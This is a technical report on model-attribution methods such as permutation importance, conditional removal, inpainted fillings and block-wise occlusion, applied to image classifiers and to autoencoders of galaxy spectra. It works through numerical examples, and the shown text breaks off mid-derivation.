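Greater overlap between features does not raise their importance in the true function. If each feature's covariance with the outcome stays the same, its coefficient must shrink as the overlap grows, and its importance falls. If the coefficient stays the same, so does the importance. The inflated scores come from fitted models, which have to extrapolate. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), the expanded version of the earlier paper, distinguishes shuffling the inputs of a known function from shuffling those of a model that only estimates it.

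Both effects can occur in the same model. Training may spread the weight over many correlated pixels, which lowers each pixel's score, while extrapolation changes the scores by an unknown amount, often raising them. A map of the scores for a real spectrum does not show which effect is larger.

### Conditional permutation

One remedy is conditional removal. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, do this with a second model. For the input (2, 2) and a correlation of 0.8, the steps are:

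1. Train the second model to predict x₁ from the other features. For x₂ = 2, it predicts 1.6.
2. Subtract the prediction from the real value, which leaves a residual of 0.4.
3. Shuffle the residuals across all examples. This example might receive −0.5.
4. Add the new residual to the prediction, which gives x₁ = 1.1, and run the original model on (1.1, 2).

The feature's importance is the rise in error, averaged over examples and repeated shuffles. Ordinary shuffling could pair x₂ = 2 with a value of −1.5, whereas here the replacement usually stays within about one unit of 1.6. The procedure assumes that the residuals have a similar spread whatever the values of the other features.

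Chamma and colleagues also show that ordinary shuffling can mislead even when the model is linear. Suppose the target is x₁, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, and the trained model is slightly wrong, at 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂. The errors in the two weights nearly cancel while the features move together, so the mean squared error is only 0.002. Shuffling x₂ raises it to 0.02, which makes x₂ appear somewhat important. Conditional permutation keeps the correlation and leaves the error at 0.002, so x₂ correctly scores zero.

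Chamma and colleagues ran simulations with neural networks and tried to limit the share of irrelevant features wrongly flagged as important to 5%. Ordinary permutation exceeded that limit as the correlations grew, while conditional permutation stayed within it. The two methods ranked the features about equally well, so the advantage of conditional permutation was that it produced fewer false positives.

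Strobl and colleagues had proposed a version for random forests that needs no second model. For each tree, it divides the data into cells at the values where the tree splits on the correlated features, then shuffles the feature of interest only within each cell. This brought the scores of correlated features close to those of independent features with coefficients of the same size, though it still overrated correlated features with small or zero coefficients.

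That near-equality probably means the cells were too coarse to preserve the correlations fully. In this design, the other three correlated features predict 87% of the variance of x₁. With exact conditional removal from the true function, x₁ would therefore get only 13% of the importance of x₅, whose coefficient is the same size. Nicodemus and colleagues, who grew larger trees, did find that the conditional scores favoured the independent features, but they could calculate these scores on only 500 of their 2,000 observations.

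### Plausible patches for images

Replacing part of an image is harder than predicting one number from a few others, because it requires a model of which pixels could plausibly appear there. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) simplifies the problem by assuming that a pixel depends mainly on its surroundings and that this relationship is the same everywhere in an image.

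Their method takes a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and the 14 by 14 patch around it, and models the pixels in the larger patch with a multivariate normal distribution. An earlier version of the work, *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), fitted this distribution to about 25,000 patches from other images. The method draws ten possible fillings for the inner patch given the surrounding border, runs the classifier on each, and averages the class probabilities. The patch's score is the difference in log odds between the original image and this average. The method then moves the patch by one pixel and repeats the process. Each pixel's final score is the average score of all the patches that contained it.

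Zintgraf and colleagues compared these conditional maps with maps made using patches from the same position in other images. The conditional maps concentrated more on the object. In the other maps, pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours had high scores, for example in a picture of a saxophone.

The method is slow. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 46,225 patch positions, so filling each one ten times requires 462,250 runs of the classifier. Zintgraf and colleagues report 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) adds that a distribution based only on a small border leaves out the wider scene, although the same patch can mean different things in different scenes.

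In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) replaced the normal distribution with an inpainter, a neural network trained to fill holes in photographs using the rest of the image. They tested it on 1,000 photographs of birds by covering the whole bird. A classifier recognised the species in 92.3% of the original photographs, 26.4% of those with the bird blurred, 13.3% with it greyed out, 8.9% with it inpainted and 4.4% with it replaced by random noise. Random noise looks nothing like a photograph, so the 4.4% may reflect the unfamiliar input as well as the lost information.

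Inpainting helped block-wise occlusion less. When Agarwal and Nguyen used the maps to draw a box around the object, the error rate was 41.9% with grey patches and 39.0% with inpainted ones. A box around the entire image did about as well as the inpainted version. The inpainter also filled in backgrounds poorly. Given only the bird, it produced scenery containing feathers and beaks.

More recent work uses diffusion models, which generate images by gradually turning noise into a picture. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion to test a detector of harbour seals in drone photographs. They replaced the seals in 44 images with plausible ice or water, and the detector found no seals in 36 of them. They also made 660 composite images that kept the seals but changed the background,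 and the detector missed the seals in only 6.4% of these. This is good evidence that the detector responds to the seals rather than the scenery. Because the seals were removed whole, the test does not show which part of the animal mattered.

Replacing the seals with boats was less reliable. Only 20 of the 44 edits produced a convincing boat, and the detector labelled half of those as seals. In one case, two replacements looked alike, but one gave no detection and the other gave a detection with a confidence of 0.45. A single realistic filling is therefore not enough to establish a score.

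Making a full map this way would also be slow. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite a figure of five days on one processor to generate 50,000 images, or about nine seconds each. At that rate, filling all 4,356 patch positions in one of Agarwal and Nguyen's maps would take more than ten hours, though newer models are faster.

Realistic fillings can also be used for purposes other than removal. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, use Stable Diffusion to repaint the pixels that a map ranks highest so that they suggest the classifier's second choice, then check whether the classifier switches to it. This test does not measure the effect of the original pixels' absence, because the new pixels add evidence for the second choice.

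### Replacements that restore what was removed

Replacing a feature with a realistic value brings back the problem of redundancy. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and the model is f = 2x₁, which does not use x₂. With a baseline of zero and the input (2, 2), ablation gives scores of 4 and 0, which describe the model correctly. Conditional removal instead replaces x₁ with the value predicted from x₂, which is also 2, so the output does not change. Both features score zero, although the output depends entirely on x₁.

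Near-copies have almost the same effect. In the earlier example of x₁ + x₂ at (2, 2), raising the correlation from 0.8 to 0.99 would reduce the score under conditional removal from 0.4 to 0.02. A fixed baseline avoids this drop, but the altered input becomes less probable as the correlation rises. No single-feature replacement can both be plausible and remove information that the other features still contain.

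Hooker and colleagues found the same trade-off in their simulation. Conditional removal and three methods that involve retraining all lowered the importance of x₁ and x₂ when the two were correlated. They consider the most reliable check to be one that removes or shuffles pairs of features together and then retrains the model.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) describes the equivalent problem in images. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An inpainter that replaces the snow using the rest of the picture as context will generate more snow, so the background scores about zero. If it replaces the dog with snow, it adds evidence for "husky". The resulting map would hide the classifier's reliance on snow, which the test should expose.

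Wider blocks reduce this problem because they leave less nearby information for restoring the missing pixels. In a row of normally distributed pixels, for example, the correlation might be 0.9 between neighbours and fall by the same factor with each further step. The two neighbours of a single missing pixel then predict about 90% of its variance. If 21 consecutive pixels are missing, the nearest remaining ones predict only 18% of the variance of the middle pixel, so a plausible filling can differ substantially from the original. This calculation assumes that more distant pixels add no information, which is often untrue of galaxy spectra.

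### What to put in a block

Block-wise occlusion usually fills the block with something simpler, such as zeros or grey. This doesn't restore the removed information, but the block itself can act as a new feature. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a classifier gave "freight car" a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey patch reduced this to 0.391. Greying out scattered parts of the background, with the car still visible, reduced it to 0.003. A map based on these drops would rank the background above the car.

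In 1,000 images, a grey patch of 53 by 53 pixels placed outside the object changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for inpainted patches. LIME, another method tested, greys out random groups of irregular image segments. The classifier assigned about a fifth of the resulting images to just three classes, "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and a kind of mushroom, because it was classifying the pattern of grey shapes instead of the original object.

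Zero is an even stranger replacement value for a spectrum than grey is for an image. A model could respond to a block of zeros as if it were very deep absorption, with a steep drop at one end and a steep rise at the other.

The values used to fill an occluded window can determine the occlusion map. Suppose a spectrum has a brightness of 10 everywhere except in a five-pixel emission line, where it is 14. The model outputs the largest difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, which is 4, at the edges of the line. The table gives the scores for a five-pixel window placed either exactly on the line or well away from it.

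| Filling | Score on the line | Score away from the line |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −6 | −6 |
| Average of the training data, here 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A straight line between the pixels on either side | 4 | 0 |

Filling with zeros creates steps of 10 wherever the window goes, so the scores are equally negative in both places. Filling with the training average happens to create steps of 4, which exactly replace those of the spectral line. Only the straight-line fill shows what the output depended on, but in the middle of a much wider spectral line it would fill a five-pixel window back in at 14, giving a score of zero. Inverse occlusion, which inserts a block of the studied spectrum into an ordinary one, can also create steps at the joins.

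Smoothing the joins reduces sharp edges but changes pixels outside the block. When Aghakishiyeva and colleagues pasted seals onto new backgrounds, they extended the outline by three pixels and blurred it slightly, and they warn that such choices affect the result. A filling can also reveal the shape of what it covers. The greyed-out birds probably remained recognisable in part because the grey area was shaped like a bird. A square window avoids this because its outline does not depend on the object.

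Picard and colleagues compared 11 fillings, including single values, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. For each one, they measured how much the classifier's scores fell and how far the altered image was from the nearest training example in the network's internal representation. The fillings that removed more information also produced images less like the training data. With most fillings, the classifier confidently assigned a class even to images that consisted only of filling, so these fillings were not neutral.

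One proposal is to generate a filling for each model by adjusting an image until the network's last internal layer is zero. This gave a better trade-off on the measures used to evaluate it, but partly by design, because an image that leaves that layer at zero necessarily produces low scores. Maps of two different models would also use different fillings, which makes the maps harder to compare.

Sarpong and Commey point out that conditional removal avoids unrealistic inputs but requires a model of the data. Without one, a practical check is to repeat the occlusion with several simple fillings and to include windows that should not affect the output. If a blank stretch of spectrum scores as highly as an emission line, the filling is probably responsible for much of the map.

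## Signals wider than one pixel and data with few underlying variables

Even when the replacement value does not itself distort the result, a single pixel may be too small a part of a spectrum to matter. Shen and Melchior expect this because signals are wide and spectra have few underlying variables. These two conditions often occur together, but either can hold without the other. If all the spectra in a survey were identical except for the brightness of one faulty pixel, a single variable would describe them all, but the signal would be only one pixel wide. If spectra were instead made of hundreds of broad bumps with independent heights, the signals would be wide, but describing them would take hundreds of variables.

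### Why a spectral line covers many pixels

A spectrograph blurs light slightly, so even light of a single wavelength reaches more than one pixel. Astronomers describe the blur by the resolution R, which is the wavelength divided by the smallest wavelength difference the instrument can separate. For DESI, *AION-1* (Parker, Lanusse and colleagues, 2025) gives R = 2,000 at 3600 Å and 5,500 at 9000 Å, which works out at 1.8 Å and 1.6 Å, or about two pixels in both cases. Each DESI spectrum comes with a "resolution matrix" describing this blur (*Data Release 1 of the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument*, 2025). Finer pixels would not remove the blur. *Autoencoding Galaxy Spectra I* (Melchior, Liang and colleagues, 2022) notes that in the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS), an older survey whose blur is also wider than a pixel, smaller pixels would just be correlated over longer runs of pixels.

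The motion of the gas usually widens a line much more. Gas moving towards the observer shifts the line to shorter wavelengths, and gas moving away shifts it to longer ones. A range of velocities Δv therefore spreads a line at wavelength λ over

Δλ = λ Δv / c,

where c is the speed of light. Ortiz and Boquien (2025), in *Interpreting anomaly detection of SDSS spectra*, use this formula to decide how much of a spectrum to mask around each line.

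A line's width is usually measured between the two points where it falls to half its peak height. Narrow lines in galaxies are typically a few hundred kilometres per second wide. The broad lines of quasars, which are galaxy centres where gas falls onto a massive black hole, are often several thousand. Alcolea, Siudek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond traditional emission-line diagnostics*, attribute the broad lines to a compact region of fast-moving gas close to the black hole.

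The table converts some widths to DESI pixels for the Hα line, which appears at 7219 Å for a galaxy at redshift 0.1. The last column assumes a bell-shaped line, equal noise in every pixel, and the best linear detector for that case, which weights each pixel by the line's expected brightness there.

| Line | Width in km/s | Width in pixels | Central pixel's share of the detector's output |
|---|---|---|---|
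| Instrument blur only | 70 | 2 | 61% |
| Narrow line | 300 | 9 | 14% |
| Moderately broad line | 1,200 | 36 | 3.7% |
| Broad quasar line | 5,000 | 150 | 0.9% |

Ablating the most important pixel for the quasar line lowers the output by less than 1%. The line appears on the map as a low, wide hump.

Noise can hide that hump. Suppose the quasar line is so faint that even its peak raises the brightness by only half the noise in a pixel. About 31% of the pixels near the peak will then be darker than the surrounding spectrum by chance, and their ablation scores will be negative when measured against a baseline without the line. The line as a whole is still clearly detected, at about five times the noise, because the evidence adds up over more than a hundred pixels.

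Alcolea and colleagues found a real example of faint, spread-out evidence. Their model identified 286 galaxies as having active black holes although the standard labels did not. In 98 of these, the model also detected broad lines, which the labels had missed because the broad Hα component was too faint in the individual spectra. When they averaged the spectra, this component became clear, with a width of more than about 1,200 km/s.

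In a linear model, single-pixel scores add up, so smoothing the single-pixel map is enough to recover a signal wider than one pixel. A signal's width is a reason to replace its pixels together only when the model is nonlinear, like the earlier line detector.

### Thousands of pixels from six numbers

The second property, compressibility, concerns how spectra differ from one another. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard linear method for compressing them, describes each spectrum as the average spectrum plus a weighted sum of fixed patterns. An autoencoder uses two neural networks instead. The encoder turns the spectrum into a few numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder approximately reconstructs the spectrum from them. *Dimensionality Reduction of SDSS Spectra with Variational Autoencoders* (Portillo, Parejko and colleagues, 2020) found that six latent variables were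 enough to reconstruct SDSS spectra well, and better than PCA did with six components.

Melchior and colleagues built an autoencoder called SPENDER and trained it on most of a set of about 650,000 SDSS spectra, each with 3,921 pixels. They tried between two and ten latent variables. The loss, their measure of error, is half the average squared difference between the spectrum and its reconstruction, in units of the noise variance. On spectra held back from training, the loss was 0.430 with two latent variables, 0.388 with six and 0.381 with ten. They judged six latent variables a good compromise.

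Liang, Melchior and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier Detection in the DESI Bright Galaxy Survey*, trained the same design on DESI spectra, again with six latent variables. The outlier that Shen and Melchior studied came from this model. Its loss on test spectra was 0.386, or an average squared error of 0.77 times the noise variance. About a quarter of the pixels were masked and counted as having no error. If the average includes those pixels, as the published formula implies, noise alone would produce about 0.75 rather than 1. The reconstructions therefore miss very little of the signal on average.

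The average error over thousands of pixels can be small even when one line is fitted poorly. For one SDSS spectrum, the improvement from six to ten latent variables is equivalent to correcting errors of three times the noise in six pixels, which could be most of a narrow line. Melchior and colleagues found that their models looked almost identical except near strong emission lines, where more latent variables helped.

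*Autoencoding Galaxy Spectra II* (Liang, Melchior and colleagues, 2023) adds that the model often fails on lines more than 100 times as bright as the surrounding spectrum. The number of variables needed also depends on the method and the kind of object. *Identifying Anomalous DESI Galaxy Spectra with a Variational Autoencoder* (Nicolaou, Nathan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that needed 50 PCA components to reconstruct a typical broad-line quasar spectrum acceptably. The paper's own autoencoder reduced the dimensionality of DESI spectra by a factor of 100.

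More recently, Alcolea and colleagues adapted SPENDER to compress the 7,781 pixels of a DESI spectrum into ten latent variables. They then classified each galaxy by the labels of its ten nearest neighbours in the latent space, and recovered 84.5% of the galaxies labelled as having broad lines. Much of the information about broad lines evidently survives the compression.

*A Multimodal Approach to Star–Galaxy Separation using SPHEREx Spectrophotometry* (2026) compares autoencoders with 6 and 12 latent variables for telling stars from galaxies. On spectra with the survey's normal noise, they scored 0.967 and 0.968, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the classifier used intermediate features of the network, so the result does not show that six latent variables are enough.

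Some newer general-purpose models have no such narrow bottleneck. AION-1, a model trained on several kinds of astronomical data, represents a spectrum of 8,704 points by a sequence of 273 codes, each chosen from 1,024 possibilities. The reconstructions account for 99.4% of the variance. *Universal Spectral Tokenization via Self-Supervised Panchromatic Representation Learning* (Shen, Lanusse and colleagues, 2025) divides a spectrum into patches of 32 pixels, about 240 for a DESI spectrum, and gives each patch its own list of numbers. The underlying galaxies are no less compressible, but these models do not compress each spectrum to six or ten numbers. Any argument about ablation that relies on the bottleneck therefore applies to SPENDER but may not apply to these models.

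### How much of a one-pixel change gets through

When a model can use only six numbers, changing one pixel alters them by an amount that the papers do not calculate but that is simple to derive for a linear encoder. The derivation below is this report's own.

Let the spectrum have N pixels and the encoder k components. Latent variable j is a weighted sum of the pixels,

sⱼ = Σᵢ uⱼᵢ xᵢ.

The components are orthonormal, as in PCA, so the squared weights of each component add up to 1, and the products of corresponding weights in any two components add up to 0.

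1. Changing pixel i by δ moves latent variable j by δuⱼᵢ. The squared length of the whole latent shift is therefore δ² Σⱼ uⱼᵢ².
2. Adding this up over all N choices of pixel gives kδ², because each component's squared weights sum to 1.
3. The average for one pixel is therefore kδ²/N, so the encoder keeps on average a share k/N of the squared length of the change.

With N = 4,000 and k = 6, the share k/N is 0.0015. Its square root is about 0.04, so the latent shift is typically about 4% as long as the original change.

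Changing W neighbouring pixels by δ each produces a change of squared length Wδ². If every component has the same weight, 1/√N, throughout the block, each latent variable moves by Wδ/√N. The squared length of the latent shift is then kW²δ²/N, so the share of squared length kept is kW/N. For 64 pixels this share is 0.096, which corresponds to 31% of the length.

That gain depends on the signs of the weights within the block.

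| Pixels changed | Signs of the weights | Length of the change | Length of the latent shift | Share of length kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | δ | 0.04δ | 4% |
| 64 | All the same | 8δ | 2.5δ | 31% |
| 64 | Random | 8δ | 0.3δ | 4% |
| 64 | Alternating | 8δ | 0 | 0% |

If the pixels' contributions have random signs, most of them cancel, and the block does no better than a single pixel in relative terms. If the signs alternate, the contributions cancel completely, so changing all 64 pixels by the same amount leaves the latent variables unchanged, even though changing any one pixel moves them.

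Partial cancellation could easily occur in a real spectrum. A component that detects a slight shift in a line will have positive weights on one side of the line and negative weights on the other, and a block covering the whole line will include both.

The average of k/N follows from the size of the bottleneck and does not depend on the pixels being correlated. Any six orthonormal components would give it, including random ones. The bottleneck therefore makes the effect of a typical pixel small even without correlation. Correlation matters for the second result, the gain of a block over a single pixel. When neighbouring pixels rise and fall together across the data, the main components tend to have similar weights at those pixels, so the pixels in a block reinforce each other.

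The average can also be a poor guide to the pixels of greatest interest. Suppose all six components have their weights on 60 pixels that contain emission lines. Those pixels then keep an average share of 6/60, or 10%, which is 32% of the length, as much as the 64-pixel block kept above. The other 3,940 pixels keep nothing, so the average over all 4,000 is still 0.0015.

### Where real encoders depart from the calculation

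A neural encoder's response to a pixel depends on the rest of the spectrum, so the pixel has no fixed weight. The scale of the latent variables is also arbitrary, because the encoder could multiply them all by 100 and the decoder could divide them by 100 without changing the reconstruction. The size of a latent shift is therefore meaningful only relative to the usual distance between galaxies in latent space.

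SPENDER also contains steps that treat single pixels very unevenly. Its encoder begins with filters 5, 11 and 21 positions wide, each followed by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each short stretch, like the maximum in the earlier examples. One unusually high value may determine the result for its stretch, and lowering a value that was not the largest changes nothing. The encoder then learns which of 72 wavelength segments to give weight to in each spectrum.

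When Liang and colleagues artificially changed the redshift of each spectrum in the SDSS version, the latent variables moved by 65% of the average distance between two randomly chosen galaxies. The latent variables should have stayed the same, because the decoder handles redshift separately. Adding two terms to the training loss cut the movement to 3.9%, while the reconstruction loss barely changed, from 0.387 to 0.389. Two encoders can therefore reconstruct spectra almost equally well but respond very differently to the same change. However, a new redshift alters pixels across the whole spectrum, so the experiment does not measure the effect of changing one pixel.

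Other evidence fits the linear picture better. Melchior and colleagues report good reconstructions even when a glitch falls directly on an important line, although the encoder has no information about which pixels are faulty. They suggest that it relies on many correlated features, such as the overall shape of the spectrum. Ablating one pixel should also have little effect on such a model. But they estimate that noise is reduced by only about a factor of two, while the linear calculation would give a factor of 26. Their estimate comes from example spectra, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that 4% is not a reliable prediction for SPENDER.

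### Small effects can still be informative

Single-pixel ablation does not necessarily fail on compressible data. The calculation shows only that a typical latent shift is small. If the bottleneck shrank every pixel's effect by the same factor, the ranking of the pixels would stay the same and the map would need only a different scale. Even very small differences are measurable, because running a model twice on the same input normally gives the same output. The difficulties come instead from noise in the spectrum, uneven shrinking and redundancy.

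A steep output can also turn a small latent shift into a large score. Liang and colleagues identify outliers with a second network that estimates the probability density p of each combination of latent variables, and the outlier score is −log p. For a single latent variable with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 1, the score at a distance r from the centre is r²/2 plus a constant. A shift of 0.04 changes the score by about 0.04 near r = 1 and by about 0.5 near r = 12. If the standard deviation were 0.01, a shift of 0.04 from the centre would raise the score by 8.

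A single pixel may therefore matter most in the spectra of outliers. But in the SDSS paper, Liang and colleagues warn that both the encoder and the probability estimate are much less reliable for outliers, because few training spectra resemble them. They advise treating very low probabilities as a sign that an object is rare, without reading much into the exact value. A large single-pixel score for an outlier might then reflect an accidental slope in the model as much as an unusual feature in the galaxy.

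Six latent variables can clearly encode information about narrow features. Liang and colleagues inspected the 200 strongest DESI outliers, and many had irregular or double-peaked narrow emission lines. Shen and Melchior's single-pixel map also highlighted a double-peaked line in the outlier they examined.

Some signals are only one pixel wide. A cosmic ray hitting a detector can make a single pixel far too bright. DESI's processing masks pixels known to be affected, but a missed one is a real defect that an astronomer would want to find. Whether ablation finds it depends on which output of the autoencoder it is used to explain. Ablating the pixel might hardly change a score based on the latent variables, because the encoder is robust to glitches. It would greatly change a score based on the reconstruction error, because that same robustness lets the decoder produce a normal spectrum without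 the spike, leaving a large difference at that pixel.

Ortiz and Boquien use such a reconstruction score on spectra with 3,773 wavelength points and report that data glitches often rank as anomalies. Suppose the reconstruction is perfect apart from noise and one bad pixel, and the error is measured in units of the noise variance. The noise gives an average squared error of about 1. If the bad pixel is off by 100 standard deviations of the noise, it adds 10,000/3,773, or 2.65. Replacing it with an ordinary value lowers the score from about 3.65 to about 1, far more than replacing any other pixel would. Replacing a 64-pixel block that contains it would lower the score by about the same amount but locate the bad pixel less precisely.

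Ortiz and Boquien also tried a version of the score that discards the largest 3% of the differences, about 113 points here, to suppress cosmic rays and bad pixels. Ablating the faulty pixel would then barely change the score, and that near-zero effect would be correct because the score no longer depends on the pixel.

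## Removing contiguous blocks: the method and what it measures

Ablating one pixel at a time suits a single faulty pixel, but a broad quasar line covers about 150 DESI pixels, and none of them matters much alone. Block-wise occlusion measures what neighbouring pixels contribute jointly. The score of a block P is

B(P) = f(x) − f(x with every feature in P replaced by its baseline value).

If P contains one feature, this is the ablation score Aᵢ. The two methods differ only in how much they remove at once.

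### The procedure

1. Choose a window size W, a stride and a filling, and run the model on the original input.
2. Place the window over the first W features and replace them with the filling.
3. Run the model on the altered input and subtract the result from the original output.
4. Restore the original values, move the window by the stride, and repeat until the windows have covered the whole input.
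5. Give each feature the average score of all the windows that covered it.

The last step turns window scores into an attribution map by giving each pixel the average score of the windows that contain it. Suppose a row has nine pixels, the window is three pixels wide, the stride is 1, and the model uses only the fifth pixel, whose ablation score is 6. Three of the seven window positions include that pixel and score 6, and the other four score 0. The averages for the nine pixels are 0, 0, 2, 4, 6, 4, 2, 0, 0. Four pixels that the model does not use have positive scores because they share windows with the one it uses.

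Some studies skip the averaging and assign each score to the pixel at the centre of the window. Here, the same measurements would then give a different map, 0, 0, 0, 6, 6, 6, 0, 0, 0. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) assigns scores this way for networks that predict how authentic an image looks.

A block's score can be either the whole drop or the drop per feature. The averaged map above adds up to 18, three times the pixel's actual effect, because each window gives its full score to all three of its pixels. Dividing every drop by W makes the map add up to 6. This only changes the scale when all windows are the same size, but it matters when blocks differ in size. If every pixel of an additive model contributes 0.1, a block of 64 scores 6.4 and a block of 32 scores 3.2, even though their pixels are equally important. The drop per pixel is 0.1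 in both. If instead only one pixel in the block contributes, and it contributes 6, the whole drop is 6 for either block size, while the drop per pixel is 0.19 for the smaller block and 0.09 for the larger. The whole drop therefore measures how much the output depends on a region, and the drop per feature measures how concentrated that dependence is.

### The first occlusion maps

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced the method for images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They had trained a network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes and wanted to know whether it located the object in a picture or relied on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across three test images. At each position, they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the activity of the group of internal units that had responded most strongly to the original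 image.

In the first image, covering a dog's face greatly reduced the probability of "pomeranian". The top label stayed the same for most positions of the square, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the face and left a ball visible. The probabilities of all classes add up to 1, so a score based on them also depends on the evidence for rival classes. Covering the ball could raise the probability of "pomeranian" without making the dog any clearer.

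A strong response inside a network is a poor guide to what its output depends on. In a photograph of a car, the most active group of internal units responded to text on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In the third image, the most active group responded to people's faces, but the classifier was most sensitive to a dog.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects. Three images are weak evidence for such a general claim, but the grey square's unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the drops, because the same square had little effect in other places.

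Their second experiment measured internal features instead of a class probability. They masked the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs facing the camera, recorded whether each internal feature rose or fell, and compared these changes between every pair of dogs. In the fifth layer, the average disagreement was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly placed masks. Hiding an eye therefore changed the features in a similar way in different dogs. In the seventh layer, the disagreement was 0.068 to 0.069 for the face parts and 0.073 for random masks, a difference well within the reported uncertainties. The result is tentative because they used only five dogs, but the method can be applied to other models. For an autoencoder of galaxy spectra, an astronomer could occlude a block and record the change in the latent variables,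 the outlier score or the reconstruction error.

Zeiler and Fergus used blocks from the start. Four years later, Ancona and colleagues adapted their method to single features.

### Settings and the number of runs

For an input of N features, the number of altered inputs is

(N − W) / stride, rounded up, plus 1,

and the original input needs one more run. Captum, an open-source library for explaining models built in PyTorch, uses this count. For a spectrum of 4,000 pixels it gives:

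| Window size | Stride | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4,000 |
| 64 | 1 | 3,937 |
| 64 | 16 | 247 |
| 64 | 64 (blocks side by side) | 63 |

Most of the reduction in model evaluations comes from the stride. A wide window moved one pixel at a time needs almost as many evaluations as single-feature ablation. With 64-pixel windows and a stride of 16, most pixels fall within four windows, but the first 16 and the last 16 fall within only one, so their scores are less smoothed. Each run of 16 pixels shares a single score because the same windows cover all of them, so the map's 4,000 values form only 250 steps. When blocks of 64 stand side by side, the last one extends past the end of the spectrum and Captum cuts it to 32 pixels, so the total drop from removing it isn't comparable with the drops from the other blocks.

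By default, Captum fills the window with zeros and moves it by 1, and it averages the scores where windows overlap. It does not accept a stride longer than the window, which would leave gaps. *Occlusion sensitivity*, a documentation page for another library, Xplique, gives a default patch of 3 by 3 pixels and a default stride of 3, so the patches do not overlap. It defines the method with Ancona and colleagues' formula for a single feature, although the default patch removes nine pixels. Without further detail, the phrase "used occlusion" in a paper could refer to any of these procedures.

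Overlapping the occluded windows makes the map smoother. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) applies occlusion to models that detect depression from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It fills windows of 50 samples with zeros, moving 25 samples at a time, and reports that the overlap reduced abrupt changes between neighbouring windows. It then combines the absolute values of the scores to rank the recording channels, so the ranking shows how strongly a channel affects the output but not in which direction.

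Images need many more runs because the window moves in two directions. Xplique's example settings, a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and a stride of 2, give 108 positions along each side of a 224-pixel image, or 11,664 in all. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* centres masks of three sizes on every pixel. This took about two hours per image for 60 networks, so the study used only one network of each type for most of its occlusion maps. Microscope slides require even more computation, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) considers occlusion feasible only for selected parts of them. For spectra, computing time is rarely an obstacle. Single-feature ablation and the 247 windows together take 4,248 runs, including the one on the original input, and the two sets of scores are more informative together than either alone.

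### Comparing a block with its pixels

Adding up the single scores of the features in a block gives a prediction for the block's score, which extends the earlier test for pairs to blocks of any size. A block score equal to the sum suggests that the features' effects add up, a score above the sum suggests redundancy inside the block, and a score below it suggests features that work only together.

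The table applies this to the small models from earlier, with zeros as the baseline.

| Model and input | Block | Sum of single scores | Block score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) | Both features | 2 | 2 |
| Line pixel minus neighbour, 5 − 4 | Both pixels | 1 | 1 |
| max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) | Both features | 0 | 1 |
| Line detector, five bright pixels | Any three pixels | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1) | Both features | 2 | 1 |
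| Line detector, three bright pixels | Those three pixels | 3 | 1 |

The first two models are linear, so the block only smooths the single-pixel map, and in the second row this smoothing hides the opposite scores of 5 and −4. In the next two, the block detects a signal that single-feature ablation misses completely. In the last two, single-feature ablation detects the signal but overstates its total effect.

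The line detector appears in both groups because only the bright line can lose some pixels and still be detected. The comparison therefore describes how the model treats one input, and the result may differ for another galaxy.

The result also depends on which output one measures. In the version of the detector that reports a probability, the single scores of five bright pixels add up to about 0.01, but the score of the block is almost 1, which looks like extreme redundancy. Before the conversion to a probability, the score of the block is 20, exactly the sum of the five single scores.

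A poor filling can also make pixels look redundant. An earlier example used a model that outputs the largest brightness difference between neighbouring pixels. Setting a single pixel to zero in a featureless part of the spectrum creates a step of 10 and gives a score of −6. The scores of five such pixels sum to −30, but zeroing all five as one block creates steps of the same height and also scores −6. The block score is above the sum, although these pixels carry no signal that could be redundant.

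A block score that equals the sum of the single scores can also mislead. Suppose a model computes max(x₁, x₂) + x₃x₄ and all four inputs are 1. The single scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 2, and removing all four inputs also lowers the output by 2. The redundancy in the first pair exactly offsets the interaction in the second. Removing each pair separately would reveal both effects.

### Why the scores differ

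*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) explains the gap by splitting the output into effects of single features and effects of groups of features acting together. A feature's ablation score contains its own effect plus the full effect of every group that includes it. A block's score contains the individual effects of all its features plus the full effect of every group that includes at least one of them.

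Suppose a group has m members inside the block. Its effect enters the sum of the single scores m times but enters the block score only once. Subtracting one from the other gives

sum of single scores − block score = the sum of (m − 1) × group effect,

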